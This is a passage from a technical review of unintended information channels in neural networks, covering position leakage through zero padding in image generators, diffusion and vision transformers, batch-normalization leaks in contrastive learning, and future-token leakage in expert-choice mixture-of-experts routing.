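| No noise at each pixel | 4.54 | 15.8 | 16% |
| Simpler generator and training | 5.21 | 19.5 | 11% |
| Margin at the borders, better upsampling | 6.02 | 24.6 | 6% |
| Filtered activation functions | 6.35 | 30.6 | 3% |
| Stronger filtering in all but the finest layers | 4.78 | 43.9 | 0.6% |
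| Learned shift and rotation of the input | 4.64 | 45.2 | 0.5% |
| Filters adjusted for each layer | 4.62 | 63.0 | 0.07% |

The researchers computed every feature map with a 10-pixel margin, which keeps the artificial edge outside the picture. They applied each activation function at double the resolution, then filtered out detail too fine for the original grid and returned to that grid.

The score fell slightly when Karras and colleagues first removed the noise, but it dropped from 63.0 to 24.5 decibels when they put the noise back into the finished generator. The noise was a source of position information, but removing it did not help while the borders and aliasing still supplied the same information. A researcher who tests one suspected source at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

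The table also can't show how much the borders contributed, because the margin was added in the same step as better upsampling. *UNet-AF* (2026) separates the two more clearly. Its image-restoration U-Net already suppresses aliasing, and switching from zero to circular padding raised equivariance by more than 5 decibels. But its main tests shift images circularly, which favors circular padding. For shifts that bring new content in at the edge, as happens when a camera moves, the network was only slightly more equivariant than two older U-Nets.

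Karras and colleagues named the finished design StyleGAN3 and compared it with StyleGAN2 on six image collections. Equivariance rose from 14–19 decibels to 59–65 decibels. The FID improved on five collections and worsened slightly, from 2.70 to 2.79, on the sixth, a set of aligned portraits. Training on high-resolution faces took 42 percent more computing time. Removing the generator's fixed frame of reference therefore caused almost no loss of image quality.

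StyleGAN3 needs coordinates of some kind to draw detail on a surface, and some of its feature maps contain coordinate patterns that move with the depicted object, unlike those in StyleGAN2. The teeth in generated faces still don't move correctly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect this is because the discriminator, which they hadn't changed, favors front teeth at particular pixels. If so, position information can reach the images through the training signal even when the generator has no access to it.

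### Why edges produce edges in a diffusion model

At each step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. With a finite training set, the best estimate is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy image. A model that followed this rule exactly could only reproduce its training images, but real models generate new ones. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two limits of convolutional networks: each output pixel depends on only a patch of the input, and the network applies the same computation at every position.

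They derived the best guess under these limits. Let $\phi_x$ be the patch of the noisy image around pixel $x$, let $\varphi$ be a patch from a training image, and let $\varphi(0)$ be its central pixel. The guess for the clean pixel is

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \sum_{\varphi \in P_x} w_\varphi\, \varphi(0), \qquad w_\varphi \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\varphi \rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right),$$

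where $\bar\alpha$ is close to 0 for almost pure noise and 1 for a clean image, and the weights sum to 1. Each pixel thus moves toward the centers of the training patches that resemble its surroundings. Different parts of the image can follow different training images, so the result is a new mosaic of familiar pieces.

The border affects $P_x$, the set of training patches allowed at pixel $x$. With circular padding, $P_x$ contains patches from every location. With zero padding, the exact zeros in a patch show how it overlaps the border, so $P_x$ contains only training patches with the same overlap. A patch at the top edge can match training patches from anywhere along that edge at the same distance from it, but a patch in a corner can match only training patches from exactly the same location.

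This reveals more about position when the patch is larger. In a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 patch overlaps the border at only 124 of the 1,024 pixels. A 17 × 17 patch, the largest that Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet can use, overlaps the border at three quarters of the pixels. At a quarter of the pixels, it overlaps two sides, which fixes the exact location. In the trained networks, the effective patch was large at the start of generation and shrank to about 3 × 3 by the end. In Zhou and colleagues' probes of Stable Diffusion, zero padding made position easier to read early in generation but not at the end, which fits this pattern.

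To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli ran it and a trained network from the same noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They took the patch size at each step from the trained network and fitted nothing else. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images (1 is a perfect match) for the border-aware formula and two alternatives. One alternative allows only training patches from exactly the same location, and the other reproduces whole training images.

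| Network and images | Border-aware | Same location only | Whole training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digits | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, clothing | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, digits | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| U-Net, clothing | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

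The match is close for a formula that itself involves no training. It supports the theory as a whole more than the border rule in particular, because the table doesn't include a version that ignores the borders of zero-padded networks.

Better evidence for the role of borders comes from ResNets that Kamb and Ganguli trained with circular padding, which removes the borders. On handwritten digits, these networks produced images that looked more like texture than single digits. The formula without borders did the same, though it matched the network less closely ($r^2 = 0.77$). The border seems to fix the digit's position in the frame, so removing this unintended information made the images worse.

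The U-Net trained on faces is the exception, because the formula that requires the same location predicted its images better. Its receptive field covers the whole image, so it can determine every pixel's position from the border, and the eyes and mouth are always in similar places in these photographs. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that the U-Net doesn't do this on the other datasets. However, the two formulas scored almost the same for digits and clothing, so the support for this conclusion comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

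### How far the patch theory extends

Researchers have since disputed where the patches come from. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a 2025 reply by Lukoianov and colleagues, who found that even the best linear denoiser for a dataset depends on nearby pixels for ordinary photographs and on distant ones for aligned faces. Imperceptible changes to the training images also changed which pixels a network relied on. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) likewise attributes locality mainly to correlations in the data. Such correlations could help explain why the U-Net behaved differently on faces. The border rule still holds because a patch that contains padded zeros reveals its position, regardless of what determined the patch's size.

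The theory also works less well for stronger networks. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) compared several formulas with a larger diffusion network on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 starting points. Kamb and Ganguli's border-aware formula reached an $r^2$ of 0.66, below the 0.72 of a simple linear denoiser. The best formula, which Niedoba and colleagues had tuned to imitate a trained network, reached 0.76. A second neural network matched the first with an $r^2$ of 0.93, so the formulas miss much of what such networks have in common.

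Other extensions leave the border out. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula for images whose pixels take only a few values. With eight values and 3 × 3 patches, the formula's most probable value matched the trained network's 92 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, but this test used circular padding, which removes the border. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) describes how correlations spread between distant pixels, assuming that every location follows the same rule.

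### When one picture's coordinates affect another

Position information from padding can also interfere when people reuse a trained model for a new purpose. Style transfer combines the layout of a content picture with the look of a style picture. One method does this in a diffusion model's attention layers by using queries from the content picture and keys and values from the style picture. Each part of the content picture should then attend to the parts of the style picture that best match it, regardless of their position.

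Xie and Kitahara (2026), in *StyleID++*, found that attention instead favors matching coordinates. In SDXL, an image generator built on a U-Net, a query in the sky attended to the top rows of the style picture. It still attended to those rows after the researchers swapped the picture's top and bottom halves, which put a white cow there. A query on a horse's hoof attended to horizontal bands caused by the zero padding, much like the lines in the traffic-light detector.

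To measure the effect, they swapped the quadrants of the style picture and tested whether attention moved with the content. An error of 0 means attention followed the content completely. They changed only SDXL's padding and did not retrain the model. ArtFID combines how well the result matches the style with how well it preserves the content, and lower is better.

| Padding | Attention error | ArtFID |
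|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.506 | 22.49 |
| Reflection | 0.128 | 21.38 |
| Replication | 0.133 | 21.34 |
| Circular | 0.000 | 21.20 |

The design of circular padding guarantees its perfect score, because exchanging diagonally opposite quadrants is the same as shifting the picture circularly by half its width and height, and a network with circular padding is equivariant to such a shift. On unaltered style pictures, the coordinates of queries and of the places they attended to still had a correlation of 0.38, down from 0.80. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since the sky is at the top of most pictures. Reflection and replication padding do not guarantee equivariance to the shift, yet they removed about three quarters of the error, which is stronger evidence that the zeros caused most of it.

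## Leaks between training examples and from future tokens

The first sign that information is leaking from other training examples, or from the tokens a model has to predict, is a training loss lower than the task should allow, whereas padding usually attracts attention when a trained model fails. The loss is low because the network receives part of the answer through a route that won't exist when people use the model. Batch normalization and expert-choice routing both create such routes, because they compare examples or tokens that the rest of the network keeps separate.

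### How one example changes another

Batch normalization rescales each channel separately, using the channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the batch:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In an image network, the mean and variance cover every position in every image of the batch, but the effect is easiest to see with two examples that have a single value each, $a$ and $b$. Their mean is $(a+b)/2$ and their variance is $(a-b)^2/4$. Without $\epsilon$, the output for the first example is

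$$y_a = \frac{a-\frac{a+b}{2}}{\frac{|a-b|}{2}} = \frac{a-b}{|a-b|},$$

which is 1 if $a$ is larger than $b$ and −1 if it is smaller. An example with the value 3 becomes 1 beside an example with the value 2, and −1 beside an example with the value 5. Its output shows only how it compares with its companion.

Larger batches reduce this influence. In a batch of 32, raising one example's value by 1 raises the mean by only 1/32. But a ResNet computes a mean and a variance for each of thousands of channels, and each of these statistics carries a little information about the whole batch.

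Batch statistics usually don't help a network predict the right answer, because researchers fill batches at random and the other images are unrelated to that answer. The network's dependence on those images then acts as noise, which can help. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers that normalized over groups of 2 to 1,024 images. Validation error was lowest with groups of 32 to 128. They think the noise at these sizes is strong enough to limit overfitting but too weak to disrupt training.

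A leak is therefore harmful only if the other examples in the batch contain information about the answer. Such a leak becomes visible after training, when the network normally switches to a fixed mean and variance for each channel, estimated from the training set. The network then processes each example independently and loses any information it had learned to get from the batch.

### Matching pictures by their companions

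The method in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, known as MoCo, supplies that ingredient by accident. It makes two altered versions of every picture, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colors. One network turns the first version into a vector called the query. A slowly updated copy of the network turns the second version into a key. The query $q$ should be similar to its own key $k_+$ and dissimilar to $K$ keys from earlier batches:

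$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(q\cdot k_i \,-\, q\cdot k_+)/\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and $k_1$ to $k_K$ are the keys from earlier batches. The designers hope that the network can match the two versions only by learning what the picture shows. But the loss rewards any similarity between $q$ and $k_+$, whatever its source.

The researchers trained with batches of 256 pictures on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and each GPU normalized its own 32 pictures. Without special precautions, both versions of a picture had the same 31 companions, so their batch statistics were similar. The paper suggests that these statistics served as a "signature" of the group. The competing keys came from earlier batches with other companions, so a network could find the right key by recognizing the signature, without learning anything about the picture.

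To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the pictures among the GPUs before computing the keys and restored the order afterwards. They did not shuffle the pictures for the queries. About 4 of a picture's 31 companions would still be the same for both versions by chance, but the two groups now had mostly different statistics.

Without shuffling, training accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9 percent. The researchers also tested the features by classifying ImageNet pictures according to their nearest neighbors, and accuracy on this test soon dropped. The same thing happened in a version that took the competing keys from the current batch, where a signature would narrow the search to the pictures on one GPU. A third version, which compared queries with stored vectors from earlier passes through the data, avoided the problem because a picture's query and stored vector came from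 different batches.

Shuffling changes only which pictures share statistics. The pictures, the network and the loss function stay the same, so the experiment is strong evidence that the information came through batch normalization. The researchers didn't decode the signature from the activations, so its exact form remains a guess.

### Batches with a pattern

Wu and Johnson repeated an earlier experiment that deliberately creates such a leak. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet pictures and put exactly two pictures from each of 16 classes into every normalization batch. Each picture therefore always had a companion from its own class, whereas the chance of this in a random batch of 32 is only about 3 percent. If a blurred animal could be either a wolf or a husky, the network could benefit from batch statistics that show signs of a clearer husky elsewhere in the batch.

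They tested the trained network in three ways. It predicted well when it used batch statistics and the test batches contained the same pairs. It did badly with batch statistics from random batches, and also with fixed statistics. The network normalized the random batches just as it had normalized batches during training, so its failure on them can't come from the switch to fixed statistics and shows that it had learned to rely on the pairs.

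Patterns of this kind also arise in ordinary use. Mask R-CNN, an object detector, proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region in a second stage. One image typically yields hundreds of regions, which overlap and show related things. Wu and Johnson added batch normalization to the second stage and trained it with different groupings, always using 16 images per training step. The table gives the average precision for the predicted boxes.

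| Normalization during training | Images per GPU | Statistics during testing | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate on each GPU | 1 | Fixed | 30.7 |
| Separate on each GPU | 1 | From the test image | 41.5 |
| Separate on each GPU | 2 | Fixed | 40.1 |
| Separate on each GPU | 2 | From the test image | 41.3 |
| Separate, regions shuffled among GPUs | 1 | Fixed | 41.7 |
| Shared by all GPUs | Any | Fixed | 41.7 |
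| None | 2 | None | 41.1 |

The first two rows describe the same training setup. Taking the statistics from the test image raised the score by almost 11 points, and so did shuffling the regions during training. Wu and Johnson conclude that the second stage had come to depend on information that regions from the same image revealed about one another.

This experiment separates the possible causes less well than the one with paired classes. A single image can have unusual statistics, so a network trained on one image at a time may do badly with fixed statistics even if it never exploited the other regions. Such a mismatch can have a large effect. Wu and Johnson trained a classifier with normalization batches of two random images, so the other image in the batch had no useful connection to the label. The error was still about 6.5 percentage points lower when they tested with batch statistics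 than with carefully estimated fixed statistics. Shuffling a detector's regions removes both the shared information and the unusual statistics, so the 11 points may have come from either.

The same dependence can be legitimate in the detector, which may use statistics from all regions of a test image because they are all available when it runs. An image classifier usually has to classify each picture alone, so it can't rely on having a second picture of a husky.

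### How a later token displaces an earlier one

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every token for every expert. In token-choice routing, the router sends each token to its highest-scoring experts, so one token's assignment doesn't depend on the others, but some experts may receive far more tokens than others. Expert-choice routing evens out the load by having every expert take the same number of tokens from the pool, but tokens then compete for places, so one token's assignment can depend on the others.

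Suppose that a pool has four tokens and that one expert takes two of them. The first three tokens are the same in two texts, but the fourth differs:

| Token | Score in text A | Expert takes it | Score in text B | Expert takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | No | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 0.375 | Yes | 0.375 | No |
| 4 | 0.3125 | No | 0.4375 | Yes |

At position 3, the model must predict token 4. The expert processes token 3 in text A but not in text B, so the vector at position 3 depends on token 4. This breaks prefix invariance even though the causal mask is correct, because the mask controls only attention.

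Replacing one token can change an expert's decision about at most one other token, the one closest to the cutoff. The effect can still spread, because every token after the displaced one may attend to it. Gradient descent can then adjust the router's scores to make the displacements more informative.

When the finished model writes a text, the later tokens don't exist yet. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a mismatch between training and use, since the model has learned to rely on information it no longer receives. Wang and colleagues point out that any rule for balancing the experts would leak in the same way as expert choice if it used the load from the current text.

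### Counting the possible assignments

Wang and colleagues arrived at their estimate of about 50 bits per token by counting the possible assignments. Let a pool contain $T$ tokens and a layer $N$ experts, with each token going to $K$ experts on average. Every expert then takes the fraction $R = K/N$ of the pool, or $RT$ tokens. It can choose them in $\binom{T}{RT}$ ways. For all $N$ experts together, the information per token is at most

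$$I = \frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{RT} > K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}.$$

The inequality holds because the binomial coefficient is a product of $RT$ fractions, each larger than $(1-R)/R$.

For $K = 2$ and $N = 16$, $R$ is 0.125 and $(1-R)/R$ is 7, so each layer can carry more than $2\log_2 7 \approx 5.6$ bits per token, and nine layers can carry more than 50. These figures are lower bounds because the inequality leaves out part of the count. For large pools, the full value of $I$ is about 8.7 bits per layer, or 78 bits for nine layers.

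Either total is more than enough to identify the next token. But it measures all the information the assignments could carry, not just information about future tokens. Much of an assignment reflects the token's own score and the scores of earlier tokens, which the model is allowed to use.

### A loss that falls too far

To test whether a model learns to use the leak during training, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the pool. The pool held a quarter of a training sequence (512 tokens), one sequence (2,048) or four (8,192). The loss was abnormally low, by about 10 percent, with the smallest pool but not with the other two.

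They then shuffled the tokens of the whole batch before dividing them into pools of 512, so a token competed mainly with tokens from unrelated texts. In the main text they say that this mitigated the drop, and in a figure caption that it eliminated the drop. The control resembles the one in MoCo, since the tokens still compete, but no longer with tokens from the text the model has to predict.

Leakage is the best explanation for the result with 512 tokens. A small pool also makes the selection noisier, because its best tokens may be unusually good or bad, but that noise should raise the loss, and here the loss fell.

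The size of the drop roughly indicates how much of the capacity the model used. Wang and colleagues' main models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, reached perplexities between 7.9 and 9.6, or a loss of roughly 3 bits per token. If the 2-billion-parameter model had a similar loss, a 10 percent drop was worth about 0.3 bits per token, compared with a capacity of more than 50 bits per token in their nine-layer example.

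The counting argument doesn't explain why pool size mattered. The length $T$ cancels out of the lower bound, so the estimate is the same for 512 tokens as for 8,192.

### One cutoff for the whole pool

A different way of measuring the leak accounts for the pool size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, ask how much a router would need to know about the future to reproduce an expert's choices one token at a time. Imagine that someone who has all the scores in the pool writes a note $A$ for a router that receives the scores one by one. The note is good enough if the router can decide about every token $t$ from the scores so far and the note:

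$$z_t = g_t(r_{1:t},\, A),$$

where $r_{1:t}$ are the scores up to token $t$, $z_t$ is 1 if the expert takes the token and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is any fixed rule. The future leakage is the length in bits of the shortest note that works for every possible sequence of scores. This definition leaves out everything the router could infer from the past.

The expert's cutoff is such a note. The expert takes every token that scores at least 0.375 in text A above, and at least 0.4375 in text B. If no two scores are equal, a router with the right cutoff can decide about each token as it arrives. If the cutoff is stored in $b$ bits, the leakage is therefore at most $b$ bits per expert for the entire pool, however many tokens it contains. Common number formats use 16 or 32 bits.

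With unlimited precision, the bound disappears, because a number can have infinitely many digits. Sun and colleagues construct the worst case by placing each new score halfway between the highest rejected and the lowest accepted score so far. The scores in the table follow this recipe, with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. The first three scores are the same in both texts, so they don't reveal whether the expert will take the third token. In such sequences, every possible selection needs its own message, so the leakage is $\log_2\binom{T}{k}$ bits for an expert that takes $k$ of $T$ tokens.

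This total grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' constant number of bits per token. A pool of $T$ tokens has only $2^T$ subsets, so $\log_2\binom{T}{k}$ can't exceed $T$. Sun and colleagues therefore can't be right that the total is of order $T\log T$ and that their construction leaks at least that much. For an expert that takes 64 of 512 tokens, $\log_2\binom{T}{k}$ is about 274 bits, whereas $T\log_2 T$ is 4,608.

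### Reconciling the two bounds

Wang and colleagues count all the selections an expert could make, which allows more than 50 bits per token. The cutoff argument instead takes the scores so far as known, so the only uncertainty left is a single number shared by all the tokens in the pool. That limits the information to a fixed total, which becomes negligible in a large pool.

Neither paper divides this total among the tokens. In the nine-layer model with 16 experts per layer, the note for the whole network consists of 144 cutoffs, or 2,304 bits at 16 bits each.

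| Tokens in the pool | Largest possible leak per token | Share of a 3-bit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.5 bits | All of it |
| 2,048 | 1.1 bits | 38% |
| 8,192 | 0.28 bits | 9% |
| 524,288 | 0.004 bits | 0.1% |

With 32-bit cutoffs, all of these values double. In very small pools, counting the possible selections gives a tighter limit than the cutoff does. An expert that takes 4 of 32 tokens has 35,960 possible selections, or about 15 bits, which is slightly less than a 16-bit cutoff. In the pools that researchers use, the cutoff gives a much tighter limit.

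The table helps explain Wang and colleagues' results. With 512 tokens, a leak of 4.5 bits could in theory remove the entire remaining loss. That isn't enough to identify an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 32,000, but the context has already ruled out most of the candidates. The trained model seems to have gained about 0.3 bits, or 7 percent of the limit. If it had used the same share with 2,048 tokens, its loss would have fallen by about 2.5 percent, which is much harder to notice than 10 percent. The larger pools may therefore have leaked information even though the loss didn't visibly drop.

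These limits assume an ideal code. To reach them, the router would have to encode a compressed description of the upcoming text in the digits of its cutoffs, and the earlier tokens would have to decode it. Nothing suggests that gradient descent finds such a code. Even so, a tenth of the loss is a large effect because it can easily exceed the difference between two competing designs.

### What happens when the future tokens are gone

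Sun and colleagues also trained expert-choice models with pools of different sizes and tested them without access to future tokens. During testing, an expert processed a token if the token's score exceeded a running average of that expert's earlier cutoffs. The models had 575 million parameters, about a third of them active for any token, and were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Pool size | Loss in training | Loss in the causal test | Difference |
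|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 2.874 | 2.910 | 0.036 |
| 8k | 2.844 | 2.845 | 0.001 |
| 64k | 2.836 | 2.841 | 0.005 |
| 512k | 2.840 | 2.843 | 0.003 |

The model with the smallest pool had the highest training loss, so it showed no abnormal drop. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for 2,048 tokens. But it was also the only model whose loss rose clearly when the future tokens were removed. A token-choice model scored 2.893 on the same test. The small-pool model's training loss was lower than this, which would have made it look better, but its loss without future tokens was higher.

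Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to noise. A pool of 2k tokens is a single text, and the expert has to take a fixed share of it even if the text suits the expert unusually well or badly. The cutoff therefore varies from text to text, and a model that has adapted to this variation does worse with a constant cutoff. A detector that has normalized one image at a time has the same problem.

A small leak could also have contributed. The gap is equivalent to about 0.05 bits per token, and at this pool size the model's cutoffs could in theory leak more than 1 bit per token. Noise may have raised the training loss by more than a leak lowered it, hiding the leak, and the losses alone can't separate the two effects. With the largest pool, the cutoffs could leak at most about 0.005 bits per token, which is too little to matter.

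### Two ways for other tokens to affect a score

Other tokens can influence expert choice through the scores as well as the ranking. Some routers apply a softmax across the tokens, which divides each token's score by a sum over the whole pool. A later token then changes the scores of all earlier ones, even if it displaces none of them.

In *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) replace this softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each score from one token alone. They argue that this effectively mitigates the leakage, and they report a better loss. The sigmoid does stop later tokens from affecting earlier tokens' scores, but the method still ranks all the tokens in a sequence against one another, so a high-scoring later token can still push out an earlier one. The better loss doesn't establish that the leakage is mitigated, because a leak would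 also improve the loss unless the test hides the future tokens.

Their method may still leak less than ordinary expert choice, for a different reason. It ranks all token-expert pairs in a single list, so each layer has one cutoff for the sequence instead of one per expert. By the cutoff argument, a layer with 16 experts could then leak at most a sixteenth as much.

### Pools that mix texts

Large pools keep leaks from future tokens small partly because they combine many texts. The processing of each text then depends on the others in the pool, much as an image's activations under batch normalization depend on the other images in its batch. During training, this is mostly harmless noise because the texts are unrelated. But a company serving a model to many customers may also process their requests together. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024)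 showed in a small test model that routing shared across a batch can expose one user's text to another.

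## Using, closing and testing for unintended channels

Designers can make deliberate use of a side effect that others discovered. In 2020, Islam and colleagues reported that image networks get position information from zero padding. The following year, several new vision transformers used zero-padded convolutions instead of position codes.

### Zero padding as a position code

A vision transformer usually adds a learned vector to each image patch, one for each position in the grid. Larger images require interpolating this table of vectors, which tends to lower accuracy. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (Chu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) replaced the table with a convolution. The model arranges the patch vectors in their original grid, applies a 3 × 3 convolution with zero padding, and adds the result to the vectors. The padding changes the output for patches at the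 edge, and attention can pass this information about position to the other patches.

They compared several sources of position information in a transformer with about 6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet:

| Source of position information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Relative encoding | 70.5% |
| Learned vector for each patch | 72.2% |
| Sines and cosines | 72.3% |
| Convolution with zero padding | 72.4% |
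| The same, with random frozen weights | 71.3% |
| Convolution without padding | 70.5% |

The padded convolution gained 4.2 points over no position information, and removing the zero padding reduced that gain by 1.9 points. The remaining 2.3 points don't depend on the border and probably come from mixing each patch with its neighbors, which gives the model information about which patches are adjacent. Extra weights alone explain little of the gain, because twelve 1 × 1 convolutions, which have more weights but don't mix neighboring patches, reached only 68.6 percent.

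Chu and colleagues attribute the 1.9-point loss to the lack of absolute position information. The labeled object is usually in the middle of an ImageNet photograph, so it helps to know which patches are near the center. Some of the loss could instead occur because an unpadded 3 × 3 convolution turns a 14 × 14 grid into a 12 × 12 one, which may leave the outermost patches without any encoding.

Another of their experiments supports the border explanation. A 3 × 3 convolution placed before the first transformer layer gave 70.6 percent, and a 27 × 27 convolution gave 72.5 percent. A filter 27 patches wide reaches 13 patches to each side, so it covers the whole row of 14 wherever it is centered. At patch $p$ it also covers $14-p$ zeros on the left, a different number for each position in the row. A single layer can therefore compute each patch's exact coordinates. But the larger filter also mixes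 more patches, which may also have helped.

Chu and colleagues also call their encoding translation-invariant, and say that the whole model is too when global average pooling produces its final output. This conflicts with their explanation of the padding result, because a model that can tell which patch is in the center can respond differently when the object moves. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) resolves the conflict by using circular padding in the same convolution. This makes that part of the model exactly equivariant but removes the absolute position information that the zeros supplied.

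The padded convolution adapts well to larger images. When Chu and colleagues enlarged the test images from 224 to 384 pixels without retraining, accuracy rose from 72.4 to 73.2 percent with the convolution and fell from 72.2 to 71.2 percent with learned vectors.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SegFormer*, found a similar advantage in a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene. They put a 3 × 3 convolution into each feed-forward layer, explicitly using zero padding "to leak location information". They then compared overlap scores on tiles 768 pixels wide and high and on whole images of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels:

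| Position information | Tiles | Whole images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position codes | 77.3% | 74.0% | 3.3 |
| Padded convolutions | 80.5% | 79.8% | 0.7 |

This is good evidence that the convolutions help, but weak evidence that the padding does. Xie and colleagues didn't test an unpadded version, and the convolutions also let neighboring patches exchange information. SegFormer also uses zero-padded convolutions to divide the image into patches and to reduce resolution. If the version with position codes kept those layers, it also had information about the border.

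Other designs adopted the method for similar reasons. *PVT v2* (2021) replaces a fixed-size code with what it calls zero padding position encoding. *Fast Vision Transformers with HiLo Attention* (2022) uses padded convolutions because relative codes had to be interpolated for each new resolution, which slowed the model considerably. SegFormer's encoder is still in use, but *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains the encoder's lack of position codes by the exchange of information between neighboring tokens and doesn't mention the zero padding. A user who accepted that explanation might switch to circular padding without expecting to lose position information.

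### Language models that omit some position codes

Designers of language models have also begun to leave out position codes, though usually only in some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes how several public models handle position. In Command R7B, three of every four layers use RoPE and limit each token's attention to a window of 4,096 tokens. The fourth uses no position code, and its attention covers the whole text. SmolLM3 also omits RoPE in one layer out of four. The paper also lists Llama 4 and MAI-Thinking-1 as models that treat position differently across layers. According to Dawes and colleagues, Kimi K3 combines global attention that has no position codes with gated linear layers, which keep a running summary of the text and so receive its order directly.

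The reasons for using position codes in only some layers are mostly practical. Dawes and colleagues note that RoPE takes extra computation and makes it hard to extend a model to longer texts. But models with no position codes perform worse than RoPE models on texts of the length they were trained on. The mixed designs get order from the local layers and keep codes tied to particular distances out of the global layers. In Dawes and colleagues' experiments, smaller local windows also gave a lower loss, though they call this evidence preliminary.

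Omitting the codes changes how a model finds information. Enouen and Galhotra used prompts that place objects in boxes and then ask which box holds a particular object. They transplanted activations from a second prompt with a different arrangement. The model's new answer showed whether it was looking for a place in the list or for the identity of an object or box. They compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings:

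| Position codes | Answers by place | Answers by identity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, global attention in every layer | 17.6% | 58.2% | 0.30 |
| RoPE, alternating local and global layers | 19.4% | 48.7% | 0.40 |
| RoPE in the local layers only | 10.0% | 70.0% | 0.14 |

Removing RoPE from the global layers roughly halved the use of position but didn't end it. After further training on longer texts, the ratios were 0.26 and 0.27 for the two designs with RoPE throughout, and 0.13 for the design without it in the global layers. The first two had differed by 0.10 before this training, so small differences between single training runs mean little here. The drop without RoPE in the global layers appeared both before and after this training.

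The same pattern held across 22 public models. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary the encoding between layers. Enouen and Galhotra found that the mixed design was better at retrieving several items from a long text but worse at distinguishing similar ones. This makes sense if the mixed design relies more on an item's content than on its position.

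### Do position codes hurt on longer texts?

Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models without position encodings generalize best to texts longer than those in training, on tasks such as addition and sorting. Later studies also found that the encoding matters, but they differ on which one is best.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers on a main task and longer, related tasks at the same time. In one experiment, the main task was adding numbers of up to 16 digits. The related tasks used numbers of up to 32 digits and required only part of the calculation, such as finding where to carry. A model trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but a model also trained on the related tasks could often add numbers of up to 32 digits. An unrelated task of the same length didn't help, so exposure to long inputs wasn't enough.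 Results varied considerably between training runs.

When Cai and colleagues removed RoPE, this transfer became notably weaker in most tasks. They regard this result as separate from Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding. The two are compatible because Cai and colleagues' models had seen the longer lengths in another task, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues tested entirely new lengths.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every text at 256 tokens, so the models were never tested on new lengths. Each model had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or longer in the test. All the models did well within the training range. Outside it, the model without position codes did best and the one with RoPE did worst, so RoPE's difficulty isn't limited to positions the model has never encountered.

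Nevermann and Gros added a related task and got almost the opposite of Cai and colleagues' result. The second task was to copy only the even numbers, at delays of 25 to 35 tokens. It mostly hurt the RoPE model at new delays, while models with no position codes or with ALiBi mostly benefited at moderate distances. When they moved the second task to delays of 45 to 55 tokens, the other two models got worse at ordinary copying, even at delays within the copying task's training range, but the RoPE model didn't.

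Two theoretical studies help explain why the answer depends on the task. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single attention head on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed distance back. When the head had to copy the token directly before the last one, accuracy with RoPE fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. With learned position vectors, accuracy was about 0.07 on texts longer than those used in training, barely above chance (0.05), because training had never adjusted the vectors for the extra positions.

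In every run, the RoPE head still gave the most attention to the correct distance. Its accuracy fell because more tokens shared the attention. Singh and colleagues fitted the weight on the correct token in a text of length $L$ as

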